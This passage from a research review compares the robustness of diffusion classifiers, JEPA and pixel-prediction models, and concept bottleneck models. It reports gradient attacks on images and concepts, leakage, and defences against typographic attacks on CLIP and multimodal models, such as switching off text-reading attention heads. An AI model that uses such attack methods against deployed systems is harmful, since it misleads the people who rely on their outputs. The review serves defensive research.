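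Li and colleagues attribute the gains to what each model has to learn. An ordinary classifier can label most Waterbirds pictures correctly from the background. Once it does so with confidence, its loss on those pictures is almost zero, so further training on them teaches it little about the birds. It can then memorise the few exceptions. A diffusion model has to predict the noise over the whole picture, so it has to learn about the bird as well as the background.

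They tested this explanation on a fifth collection, of online comments, using a model that predicts text. The ordinary classifier soon stopped learning from comments that fitted the misleading pattern, while the generative one kept learning from them. The ordinary classifier scored 35.7% on the worst group, and training the same network to predict the text as well as the label gave 35.4%. The score rose to 61.4% only when the network had to predict the text given each label and the researchers chose the label that best explained the text, but accuracy on ordinary comments then fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

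This result is important even though it comes from text. The network in the middle also learned to account for the whole input, but this didn't help because the network still made its decision in the ordinary way.

#### When the misleading cue still wins

Modelling every cue doesn't mean giving every cue equal weight. Li and colleagues studied the weighting with linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple generative classifier. If the cues vary independently within each class, the weight of a cue is the difference between its averages in the two classes, divided by its variance within a class:

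$$w=\frac{\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the true feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its weight is 2/0.0225, or about 89. Now suppose a spurious cue is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the class 90% of the time. It has averages of ±0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, and it has little effect on the classifier's output.

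If the true feature varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.6, its weight drops to 5.6 and the spurious cue has 80% as much influence as the true feature. In the researchers' simulations, the generative classifier then did worse than an ordinary one on both typical and misleading examples. So a generative classifier might still rely on snow if polar bears vary more in appearance than their backgrounds do.

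### Diffusion models under attack

An attacker can compute how each pixel affects a diffusion classifier's errors, just as with CLIP. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, attacked several systems on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a limit of 8/255:

| System | Ordinary pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two older generative classifiers | 95.0% and 95.9% | 0% |
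| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% |
| Diffusion classifier with image correction | 89.9% | 75.7% |
| Ordinary classifier with image correction | 87.9% | 71.7% |
| Best network trained on attacked images | 93.4% | 70.9% |

Two of these classifiers scored zero, so being generative is evidently not enough to make a model robust. The plain diffusion classifier did better without training on attacked images. CLIP's average accuracy was close to zero when attacks were held to a quarter of this limit, although that test used larger images and many more classes.

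Before classifying a picture, the system corrects it by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 to make the picture more probable according to the diffusion model, regardless of its label. Most of the protection comes from this correction, which protects an ordinary classifier almost as well. Choosing the label with the diffusion model adds only four percentage points, or about 20 of the 512 pictures.

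Defences of this kind have often looked stronger than they were, because randomness and long computations make it hard for an attacker to find the right gradient. DiffPure, an earlier method, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its reported accuracy under attack was 71.3%, but Chen and colleagues reduced it to 44.5% with a better attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a robustness of only 16.8% for such purification when the randomness is controlled.

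Chen and colleagues adapted their attacks to their own defence. However, an attack with exact gradients needed so much memory that they could run it only on a version with one correction step instead of five. That version scored 69.5% under the exact attack, almost the same as under their approximate attack. The full system's 75.7% was measured under the approximate attack, so a stronger attack might still lower it.

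*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) also derives mathematical guarantees that no change within a certain distance of an image can alter the label a diffusion classifier gives it. But according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, a public robustness ranking, still rely on adversarial training.

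#### The cost of one answer

A diffusion classifier runs its network once for each combination of label and noise sample. Li and colleagues used 100 noise samples per label, so choosing between two kinds of bird takes 200 runs. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same procedure would take 100,000 runs per picture, while a ResNet-50 needs one.

Chen and colleagues modified their network to predict the noise for all labels in a single run. Using fewer noise strengths had little effect on ordinary accuracy but significantly weakened the protection against attacks. Jaini and colleagues consider the method too slow for practical use, as do Li and colleagues.

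### Predicting pixels or predicting representations

Models can also learn features without labels by predicting pixels. Masked autoencoders, for example, learn by filling in hidden parts of images, and developers can then train a small classifier on the learned features. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for predicting an abstract representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels, a design he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

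As *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes it, a JEPA has an encoder for the visible part, a second encoder for the hidden part and a predictor that connects them. If *x<sub>v</sub>* is the visible part and *x<sub>h</sub>* the hidden part, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixels}}=\lVert d(f(x_v))-x_h\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}}=\lVert g(f(x_v))-\bar f(x_h)\rVert^2$$

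Here *f* is the encoder, *d* turns its output back into pixels, *g* is the predictor and *f̄* is the second encoder, often a slowly updated copy of *f*. If the hidden part of the image shows grass, the pixel loss penalises every misplaced blade, but the JEPA loss can be low if *f̄* represents only that there is grass. *f̄* could give every image the same representation, which would make prediction trivial. Updating it separately from *f* helps to prevent this.

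#### What the theory predicts

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, analysed both methods in simplified networks with *L* linear layers. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), a study of brain recordings, restates their result in terms of ρ, the slope of the line that predicts a feature's value in the target from its value in the input. After training, the strength with which the network passes on the feature is

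$$w_{\text{pixels}}=\rho^{\,L/(L+1)},\qquad w_{\text{JEPA}}=\rho^{\,L}$$

With four layers, a predictable feature with ρ = 0.9 ends up at 0.92 in the pixel-predicting network and 0.66 in the JEPA. A noisy feature with ρ = 0.3 ends up at 0.38 in the pixel-predicting network and 0.008 in the JEPA. The ratio of the predictable feature to the noisy one is 2.4 to 1 in the pixel-predicting network and 81 to 1 in the JEPA.

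This filter removes unpredictable details, which aren't always the irrelevant ones. Snow in one part of a picture is easy to predict from snow in the rest, so training encourages a JEPA to represent it even when it is irrelevant. A small mark that distinguishes two species may be lost because it is hard to predict.

The theory by Van Assel and colleagues, which found that neither approach is always better, concerns reconstruction and joint embedding more generally. It becomes quite simple if the only alteration during training is extra noise of the same kind as the irrelevant features. Let α² be the strength of this extra noise relative to those features, *v*<sub>irr</sub> the largest variance of an irrelevant feature and *v*<sub>imp</sub> the smallest variance of an important one. With unlimited data, the methods keep the right features when

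$$\text{reconstruction: }\;\frac{v_{\text{irr}}}{1+\alpha^2}<v_{\text{imp}},\qquad \text{joint embedding: }\;\alpha^2>0$$

Reconstruction needs α² to exceed 8 when the irrelevant feature has nine times the variance of the important one, while joint embedding needs only a small amount of the right noise. If the irrelevant feature has the lower variance, reconstruction succeeds without extra noise, but joint embedding still needs some.

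#### What the measurements show

Van Assel and colleagues also compared real networks. They trained a masked autoencoder and DINO, a joint-embedding method, with the same architecture on the same 100 ImageNet classes, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features. These are the accuracies with mild and severe damage to the images:

| Damage | Masked autoencoder | DINO |
|---|---|---|
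| Pixelation | 64.9% → 46.8% | 68.7% → 60.2% |
| Random noise | 61.6% → 44.8% | 67.6% → 59.0% |
| Zoom blur | 64.1% → 51.3% | 69.4% → 64.9% |

On average, the masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy and DINO lost 10.5%. This is the fairest comparison available, but the training images had the same damage as the test images, so it measures how well each method learns from damaged images more than how well it handles damage absent from training. On unfamiliar images, by contrast, Fang and colleagues found that their masked autoencoder was somewhat more robust than the joint-embedding methods they tried.

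Results for video favour predicting representations more strongly. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, compared encoders of equal size but different training data. They used each encoder to plan the movements of a simulated robot from damaged or partly hidden images. V-JEPA 2.1, which predicts representations, succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts, while VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels, succeeded in one. An older V-JEPA model with about a tenth of the training data did nearly as well as its successor on the researchers' video recognition tests, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the gap.

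The third encoder, VideoPrism, learned partly by matching videos with text, much as CLIP does with images. It succeeded in only 12 attempts. When Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out random blocks of a video, VideoPrism's features kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the originals, but its accuracy at naming actions fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's features changed more, but it still scored 46.1%. An embedding can therefore be very stable and still lose the small differences that a classifier needs.

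The choice between pixels and representations may not be the cause of these gaps. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) points out that a JEPA in its comparison also learned to predict the next moment in time, which the reconstruction model did not. A JEPA can also learn shortcuts. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, argue that a model doesn't have to learn anything more abstract if it can work out the hidden part from low-level patterns nearby. Reconstruction sometimes learns better features, too. In *Stochastic Optimal Control for Continuous-Time fMRI Representation Learning* (2025), ages predicted from brain scans had a correlation with people's real ages of 0.72 after reconstruction training, 0.52 after JEPA training, and 0.74 after a mixture of the two.

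### Why training on pixels can lead to different decisions

Masked autoencoders and diffusion classifiers both learn by restoring damaged images, but the former perform poorly on noisy or blurred images, while the latter rely on shape over texture almost as strongly as people do. They differ in both their training and how they classify images. A classifier fitted to a masked autoencoder's features can use any texture that helped to restore the pixels. A diffusion classifier compares how well it predicts the image under each label, so a patch of grass that is equally easy to predict under "cow" and "horse" doesn't affect the choice between them, even if the network used much of its capacity to learn it.

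Where a model falls between pixels and concepts therefore has to be judged by its decisions, because what it learned to predict is a poor guide. This also applies to models at the concept end, since a new final classifier alone removed most of CLIP's effective robustness.

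## What happens when a model must decide through named concepts

CLIP mixes concepts and textures in one embedding, so researchers have to work out afterwards which of them a decision depended on. A concept bottleneck model is meant to avoid this problem, because its final classifier receives only scores for named concepts. Researchers can also train the same network on the same pictures with and without the bottleneck, which is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether concepts make a model robust.

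### From pixels to concepts to a bird

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary image networks into such models by giving one layer exactly one neuron per concept and training each neuron to detect its concept. The model then has two stages:

$$\hat c = g(x),\qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The concept detector *g* turns a photograph *x* into a list of scores *ĉ*. For a crow, it might give 0.95 for "black wings" and 0.10 for "hooked beak". The final classifier *f* predicts the species *ŷ* from this list alone. If a birdwatcher corrects a wrong score, the answer changes accordingly.

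Koh and colleagues tried this on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the two stages in three ways and compared the results with the same kind of network trained without concepts:

| Training | What the final classifier learns from | Species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 24.0% |
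| Sequential | Scores from a finished concept detector | 24.3% |
| Joint | Scores from a detector that is still learning with it | 19.9% |
| No concepts | Ordinary features | 17.5% |

The bottleneck models were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary model on birds, although the detectors were wrong about only 3% of the concepts. They were slightly better than the ordinary model at grading arthritis from knee X-rays.

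To test robustness, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of background during training and a different one in the test. The bottleneck models made fewer mistakes than the ordinary network, probably because different species share concepts. Many species have black wings, for example, so black wings appeared on many backgrounds during training, and the background was a much poorer clue to any single concept than to the species.

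This advantage depends on which concepts are on the list. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) examined models for Waterbirds whose lists included background concepts as well as bird concepts. Retraining with only the bird concepts raised accuracy on the hardest groups by 6 to 13 percentage points. Retraining with only the background concepts lowered it by about 8 to 12 points but hardly affected accuracy on the training groups. So a bottleneck model with "water" on its list can learn the same shortcut as any other classifier.

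A developer can at least read the list of concepts and remove one that misleads the model, but doing so without retraining can reduce accuracy on other images. Switching off the background concepts in one model raised its accuracy on land birds over water by 40 points but lowered its accuracy on water birds over water by 53.

### When a score says more than its name

A concept score can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. Scores of 0.95 and 0.85 for "black wings" both mean yes. If crows tend to get 0.95 and blackbirds 0.85, however, the final classifier can use the difference to tell them apart. This is called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the scores *ĉ* add about the label *y* once the true yes-or-no concepts *c* are known:

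$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a model that must classify a handwritten digit as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". Both concepts are absent for the other eight digits. Four of those are odd and four are even, so for these digits the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty.

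The scores can still help, because a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. If the scores made one answer four times as likely as the other, the uncertainty would drop from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, a leakage of 0.28 bits.

Rounding every score to yes or no before passing it to the final classifier prevents leakage, but it also discards how sure the detector was. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that a model can leak even when its concepts are accurate, and that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly harm performance. The paper measures leakage by training two simple classifiers to predict the label from the same few concepts, one using the true concepts and the other using the model's scores. Leakage is present if the classifier using the model's scores performs better.

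*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task itself. A wing score might carry information about the shape of the beak, for example, or directly about the species. Either kind of leakage could let the final classifier rely on a misleading background. If the wing score rises slightly when the picture contains grass, the classifier can use the grass even though "grass" isn't on the list of concepts.

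The way Koh and colleagues labelled CUB may encourage leakage. They gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them. A detector can then score well on "black wings" by picking up anything that identifies a crow. Their background test suggests that leakage didn't cancel the benefit of the bottleneck in that case, but it doesn't show how much of the answer came from the named concepts.

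### Two studies that seem to disagree

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked the concepts themselves. They used the gradient method that works against CLIP, but looked for a perturbation δ that changes the concept scores while the model's final label stays the same:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \text{difference}\big(g(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big)\quad\text{with the label of } x+\delta \text{ equal to the label of } x$$

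Researchers tested 500 random pictures each from CUB (bird photographs), a set of knee X-rays, and a set of handwritten digits with added concepts. They skipped pictures the model had already labelled wrongly. When the model was trained jointly, they could erase 66% of the concepts it had found in the bird photographs and 62% of those in the X-rays, targeting one concept at a time. Sequential training reduced these figures to 56% and 54%.

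The attack could also add concepts. On the jointly trained bird model, it introduced about one false concept for every three that the model had found, and 92% of the original ones remained. When the attack erased and added concepts together, only about a fifth of the concepts found before or after the attack were found both times.

An attack like this matters even though the final answer doesn't change. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, the model correctly grades the arthritis in an X-ray but reports severe bone spurs that aren't there. A doctor who trusts that report might prescribe drugs or surgery.

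The changes may not always have been tiny, though. The limit for bird photographs was 0.2, which equals 51/255 if it refers to the 0-to-1 scale in the researchers' formula. That is far more than the 2/255 to 8/255 in most of the tests on CLIP.

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) reported a more favourable result in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*. Bottleneck models kept higher accuracy under attack than ordinary convolutional networks, especially with sequential training. They tested the models on CUB and a digit dataset with concepts, and gave the attacker full knowledge of each model. They used projected gradient descent, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and an attack that moves the image towards the nearest boundary between classes. Zhang and colleagues summarise the advantage as holding under weak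 to moderate attacks.

Rasheed and colleagues explain this as filtering. By the chain rule, a pixel's effect on the answer is its effect on the concepts multiplied by the concepts' effect on the answer. They argue that this product must be smaller in a bottleneck model because the concepts leave out irrelevant detail.

The chain rule applies equally to an ordinary network, which also computes features and then an answer, so it doesn't show that deciding through concepts makes a model less sensitive to pixel changes. The effect of a pixel change could be larger in either model. If the change moves a concept score by 0.5 and each unit of that score moves the species score by 4, the species score moves by 2. An ordinary feature with factors of 0.5 and 3 would move it by 1.5. The measured accuracies are therefore better evidence for a benefit than the derivation.

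The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Sinha and colleagues counted changes in the concepts while requiring the final label to stay the same, and Rasheed and colleagues counted changes in the final label. An attacker can remove "black wings" from a list of 112 attributes without changing the predicted species if the other attributes still indicate a crow. The studies also agree that sequential training is more robust than joint training. Sinha and colleagues suspect that joint training makes the concepts more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the label.

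### Changing pictures smoothly or concept by concept

Zhang and colleagues set out to resolve this conflict by controlling what changes in the picture. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. Into the middle of it they inserted a layer that translates the unfinished image into named concepts and back. This allowed them to change a picture in two ways:

- They could add noise to the generator's input, which changes the picture smoothly. The researchers call this a geometric perturbation.
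- They could switch some of the named concepts from present to absent or the reverse before the generator finished the picture. They call this a semantic perturbation.

They then showed the pictures to two classifiers built on the same ResNet-50. One was an ordinary classifier, and the other was a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which leaves a trained network unchanged and translates its features into concept scores. They used the bird dataset CUB with 15 concepts, and RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 images in ten broad classes with 18 attributes.

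The flip rate is the share of pictures on which a change to the picture alters a classifier's answer. These are the results for birds, averaged over five random sets of 200 pictures:

| Change to the picture | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Noise of size 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Noise of size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Noise of size 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
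| Noise of size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck model changed its answer more often in every row, but never by more than five percentage points. With nine comparisons, some may look significant by chance, so Zhang and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Only the difference at five flipped concepts remained significant. That result may be less certain than it looks, because the five sets came from the same pool of pictures and could overlap.

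On RIVAL-10, both classifiers changed their answers on only about 6% of the pictures, even with 10 of the 18 concepts flipped.

#### Guarantees from voting

Flip rates describe random changes, and an attacker might find a worse one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used randomised smoothing, which provides a guarantee. The method makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of copies only slightly, so it can't suddenly overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class gets a share *p<sub>A</sub>* of the votes and the runner-up gets *p<sub>B</sub>*, then no change shorter than *R* can alter the result:

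$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1, a majority share of 90% and a runner-up share of 10%, *R* is about 0.13. This certified radius covers every change up to that size, including ones no attack has found. The method has to estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, so Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 copies and cautious estimates to ensure that each guarantee holds with at least 95% confidence.

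On the bird pictures at σ = 0.1, the ordinary classifier kept its original answer for 81.7% of the pictures, with an average certified radius of 0.103. The bottleneck model kept its original answer for 77.2%, with an average certified radius of 0.092.

To certify answers against concept flips, the researchers made copies in which each concept had a fixed chance of being reversed. The radius is the number of concepts an attacker could flip without changing the vote across these copies. For birds, neither model's average radius exceeded 0.009. Since a radius is a whole number, at least 99 in 100 of the answers that entered this average had no guarantee against even one flipped concept. On RIVAL-10, the average was about three concepts for both models.

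#### An attacker instead of random noise

Zhang and colleagues then used an optimised attack on the whole system, including the generator. It could alter either the generator's input or its concept layer, and the pictures were birds that both models had classified the same way beforehand. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same:

| What the attack altered | Size | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck model |
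|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's input | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Generator's input | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concept layer | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concept layer | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

Here the bottleneck model resisted smooth changes better than the other model did, but it resisted concept changes less well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out smooth variation but also gives an attacker a new target. Smoothing helped both models by 4 to 15 percentage points.

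Oddly, the bottleneck model did worse under random smooth changes but better under optimised ones. The filtering may matter only against carefully chosen changes. Alternatively, the attack may have had more trouble finding a useful gradient through the bottleneck, in which case a better attack could shrink the advantage. Zhang and colleagues call this experiment a stress test, not a direct comparison.

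#### Similar classes and longer lists

Classes that look alike are easier to confuse, so the researchers extended RIVAL-10 with ten classes that resemble the original ones. With noise of size 0.3, the ordinary ResNet-50 changed its answer on 8.0% of pictures and the bottleneck model on 6.1%. The researchers suggest that bottlenecks are particularly useful for tasks with similar classes.

But when they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the ordinary classifier, on 10.0% compared with 6.7%. The benefit therefore depends on the network as well as on the classes.

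A longer list of concepts didn't reliably help either. A language model proposed extra concepts for RIVAL-10, and the researchers flipped ten concepts each time:

| Concepts on the list | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

The small advantage at 27 concepts is well within the variation between sets of pictures. The ordinary classifier doesn't use the list, yet its flip rate also rose and then fell. So a longer list changed the pictures the generator produced, and the rows don't isolate the effect of giving the bottleneck model more concepts.

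### Was the new answer wrong?

A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake in these tests. If the generator turns a bird's black wings white, the picture may now show a different species, in which case keeping the old answer would be an invariance error. The flip rate doesn't distinguish correct changes from sensitivity errors.

The same problem affects the smooth changes. Noise of size 0.8 changed about 4 of the 15 concepts in an average bird picture, according to the researchers' own concept classifiers. At that size, many pictures probably no longer showed the original bird. A fairer test would have people relabel each picture after the change.

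Choosing only pictures on which both models agreed gives them a common starting point, but their shared answer could be wrong. It also leaves out the pictures that only one model got right, where a difference between them would be easiest to see.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for real photographs and for bottleneck models that learn their concepts from the start. The second limit matters because a post-hoc bottleneck translates features that an ordinary network has already learned, so any reliance on texture can pass into its concept scores. Koh and colleagues trained their networks to detect the concepts, which could have changed the features themselves. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is therefore good evidence that adding a list of concepts to a finished network doesn't make it generally more robust, but it doesn't show whether training the network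 to learn the concepts would.

### How far is the nearest wrong answer?

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, looked at how much the concept scores have to change before the final classifier picks another class. If the classifier is linear, a short formula gives the answer. Let *s<sub>y</sub>* be the score of the current class, *s<sub>t</sub>* the score of another class, and *w<sub>y</sub>* and *w<sub>t</sub>* the weights that the two classes give to the concepts. The shortest distance to a wrong answer, ρ, and the attackability score, *A*, are

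$$\rho=\min_{t\neq y}\frac{s_y-s_t}{\lVert w_y-w_t\rVert},\qquad A\approx\frac{1}{\rho}$$

Suppose "hawk" leads "crane" by 1.2 and the difference between their weights has length 3. If no other class is closer, the distance is 1.2/3 = 0.4 and the attackability is 1/0.4 = 2.5. High attackability means a small change to the concepts is enough to change the prediction.

Sridhar trained a bottleneck model on 15 of CUB's species with 312 concepts. Its average attackability was 2.20, which corresponds to a distance of 0.46. The proposed defence, stability regularisation, adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger distances. The result depends on how much weight this term gets:

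| Weight of the stability term | Distance to a wrong answer | Attackability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 2.20 | 72.2% |
| 0.079 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 70.7% |
| 0.083 | 14.3 | 0.07 | 70.2% |
| 0.1 | 4,250 | Almost 0 | 61.6% |

In Sridhar's paper, the model lost about two points of accuracy at a distance of 14.3 and more than ten points at a distance of 4,250. The abstract reports the two-point loss together with an increase in distance to over 4,200, but these results come from different settings.

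The largest distances also can't be real distances between lists of concept scores. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If a model gives different answers to different pictures, every list must be within 17.7 of one that gets a different answer. An average of 4,250 suggests that the measure fails when the stability term is strong, and even 14.3 is suspiciously close to the maximum.

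Larger distances between concept lists would protect against pixel attacks only if small pixel changes barely moved the concept detector's scores. Sridhar proves that if a pixel change can move the scores by at most *L* times its size, an attacker who must move them by ρ needs a pixel change of at least ρ/*L*. But *L* can be very large in a deep network, so this guarantee is weak. The stability term acts on the final classifier and does not make the detector less sensitive to pixel changes.

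### Making the concept detector steadier

Adversarial training addresses the detector directly. Sinha and colleagues used it with attacks on the concepts instead of the final label, training only the detector at first and both stages together later. The share of concepts that an attacker could erase fell sharply compared with ordinary joint training:

| Collection | Concepts erased, joint training | Concepts erased, adversarial training | Task error, joint training | Task error, adversarial training |
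|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 66% | 23% | 19% | 28% |
| Digits | 67% | 18% | 1% | 2% |
| Knee X-rays | 62% | 1% | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The X-ray errors are differences from the correct arthritis grade, not percentages. On birds, the defence made the model's concepts more reliable but raised the species error by nine points. The X-ray figure of 1% is low partly because the researchers counted a concept as erased only if its value moved by more than 2.

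Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, accept that an attack will get some concepts wrong and try to reach the right answer regardless. Their models first estimate the probability of each attribute, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, a network built to calculate probabilities exactly, then supplies the probability of each class for every possible combination of attributes. If *a* is such a combination, the ordinary version of the model computes

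$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid a)$$

Suppose a no-entry sign in the data is always red and round with a slash. An attack makes the detector assign a 60% probability to the sign being blue. Most of the probability then falls on a blue, round sign with a slash, which may match no sign or count towards the wrong one. The robust version counts combinations that differ from a class in only a few attributes towards that class. A blue, round sign with a slash differs from no-entry in one attribute, so its 60% still counts towards no-entry.

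This works in the same way as an error-correcting code. If the usual combinations for any two classes differ in at least *d* attributes, the model can allow for

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{d-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

wrong attributes without confusing the groups. The brackets mean rounding down, so three differences allow for one error and five allow for two.

Chen and Zhao tested models that had to name the sum of five digits in an image, attacking one digit at a time with a pixel limit of 0.11. The ordinary circuit model's accuracy fell below 40%, while the robust version stayed above 80%. The robust version was no less accurate on clean images, scoring 99.5% compared with 99.4% for both the ordinary circuit and a standard bottleneck model.

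These gains depend on classes that differ in several attributes. Chen and Zhao kept only combinations of attributes that made the classes in their four collections differ in at least three ways. Two bird species that differ only in beak colour would give *d* = 1 and *r* = 0, so the method could not tolerate even one wrong attribute.

The robust version's advantage on traffic signs also shrank as the attacks became stronger. An attack on one attribute disrupted the detection of the others too, probably because the detector had learned shortcuts. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in the training pictures was white, so the detector could use the shape to judge the colour. An attack on the shape then also disrupts the detection of the colour, and the model can tolerate only one wrong attribute.

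Training the detector on attacked images reduced this spread and made both circuit models more accurate than their rivals at every attack strength tested. This agrees with a theorem in the same study that the circuit adds no weakness of its own and that the model's robustness depends only on how reliably the detector identifies attributes from the pixels.

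## Whether concept-level robustness can be engineered

A typographic attack works only if the encoder reads a word in the image and whatever makes the decision treats that word as evidence about the object. Developers have tried to block these attacks by editing the image before the model sees it, switching off the parts of the encoder that read, or training the language model behind the encoder to disregard the word. For other misleading associations, they can change the embedding by erasing an unwanted concept or changing which images it groups together.

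### Taking away the ability to read

Hufe and colleagues turned their discovery of CLIP's word-reading attention heads into a defence called Dyslexify. It chooses which heads to switch off in five steps:

1. Rank all heads by how much of their attention to the image falls on added text.
2. Switch off the highest-ranked head that hasn't been tried yet, and test the model on ordinary pictures and on pictures with misleading words.
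3. If accuracy on the pictures with words doesn't improve, switch the head back on and try the next one.
4. If accuracy does improve and ordinary accuracy is still within 1 percentage point of the original model's, leave the head off.
5. Stop when ordinary accuracy falls by 1 point or more, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

Suppose a model scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 52% under attack. Switching off one head changes these scores to 79.9% and 58%, so that head stays off. Switching off the next one as well raises the score under attack to 63% but lowers the ordinary score to 78.9%, which is 1.1 points below the original, so the procedure stops and leaves the second head on.

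Dyslexify switches off about a tenth or fewer of a CLIP model's attention heads. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised five models' accuracy on pictures with a wrong class name added by 16.7 to 22.1 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1.7 points, and that largest drop was in recognising types of aircraft. Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using computer-added text, but the defence also worked on photographs of real sticky notes.

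Dyslexify makes the models worse at reading. When they had to pick the right word from a short list, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points across the five models, and in one it fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. That loss may be acceptable for a medical classifier. In a CLIP model for skin images, adding words to the images cut accuracy on one collection from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* finds the heads without testing accuracy after every removal. For each head, the researchers draw many random directions in the space of its outputs. If *A<sub>j</sub>* is the attention that the head gives to image patch *j*, and *V<sub>j</sub>* is how strongly that patch's content points in the chosen direction, the patch's influence is

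$$r_j=A_j\,(V_j-F),\qquad F=\sum_k A_k V_k$$

A patch has a large influence if the head attends to it and its content stands out from the attention-weighted average, *F*. Suppose an image has two patches. The patch with writing has an attention of 0.6 and a strength of 1, and the other has an attention of 0.4 and a strength of 0.1. The average is 0.64, so the influences are about +0.22 and −0.22. Only positive influences count, and the only one here comes from the patch with writing, so this direction gets the maximum score for focusing on text. The researchers average the scores over all the directions and switch off heads that score well above the others in their layer.

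This took less than a minute per model with 1,280 images. The table compares accuracy averaged over five CLIP models. The first three columns are collections of pictures with misleading words, many of them on sticky notes:

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
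| Dyslexify | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Training-free method | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |

Defense-Prefix, an earlier method by Azuma and Matsui, leaves the image encoder unchanged and puts a learned token before every class name. Materzyńska and colleagues' projection filters the final embedding, but lowers ordinary accuracy more. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the task they wanted to improve, then mixed the new weights with the old ones to preserve its other abilities. Joseph and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. Hufe and colleagues point out that all of these methods need some gradient-based optimisation, unlike switching off attention heads.

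Switching off heads works much less well in multimodal language models. Dyslexify stops the heads only from writing to the class token, but models such as LLaVA also receive information about individual patches, which can still contain the word. The training-free study therefore removed the heads' output from every patch in seven newer multimodal models, but average accuracy under attack rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 points. The researchers call these gains substantial, though Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, rose only from 70.1% to 71.7%.

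### Checking the image before answering

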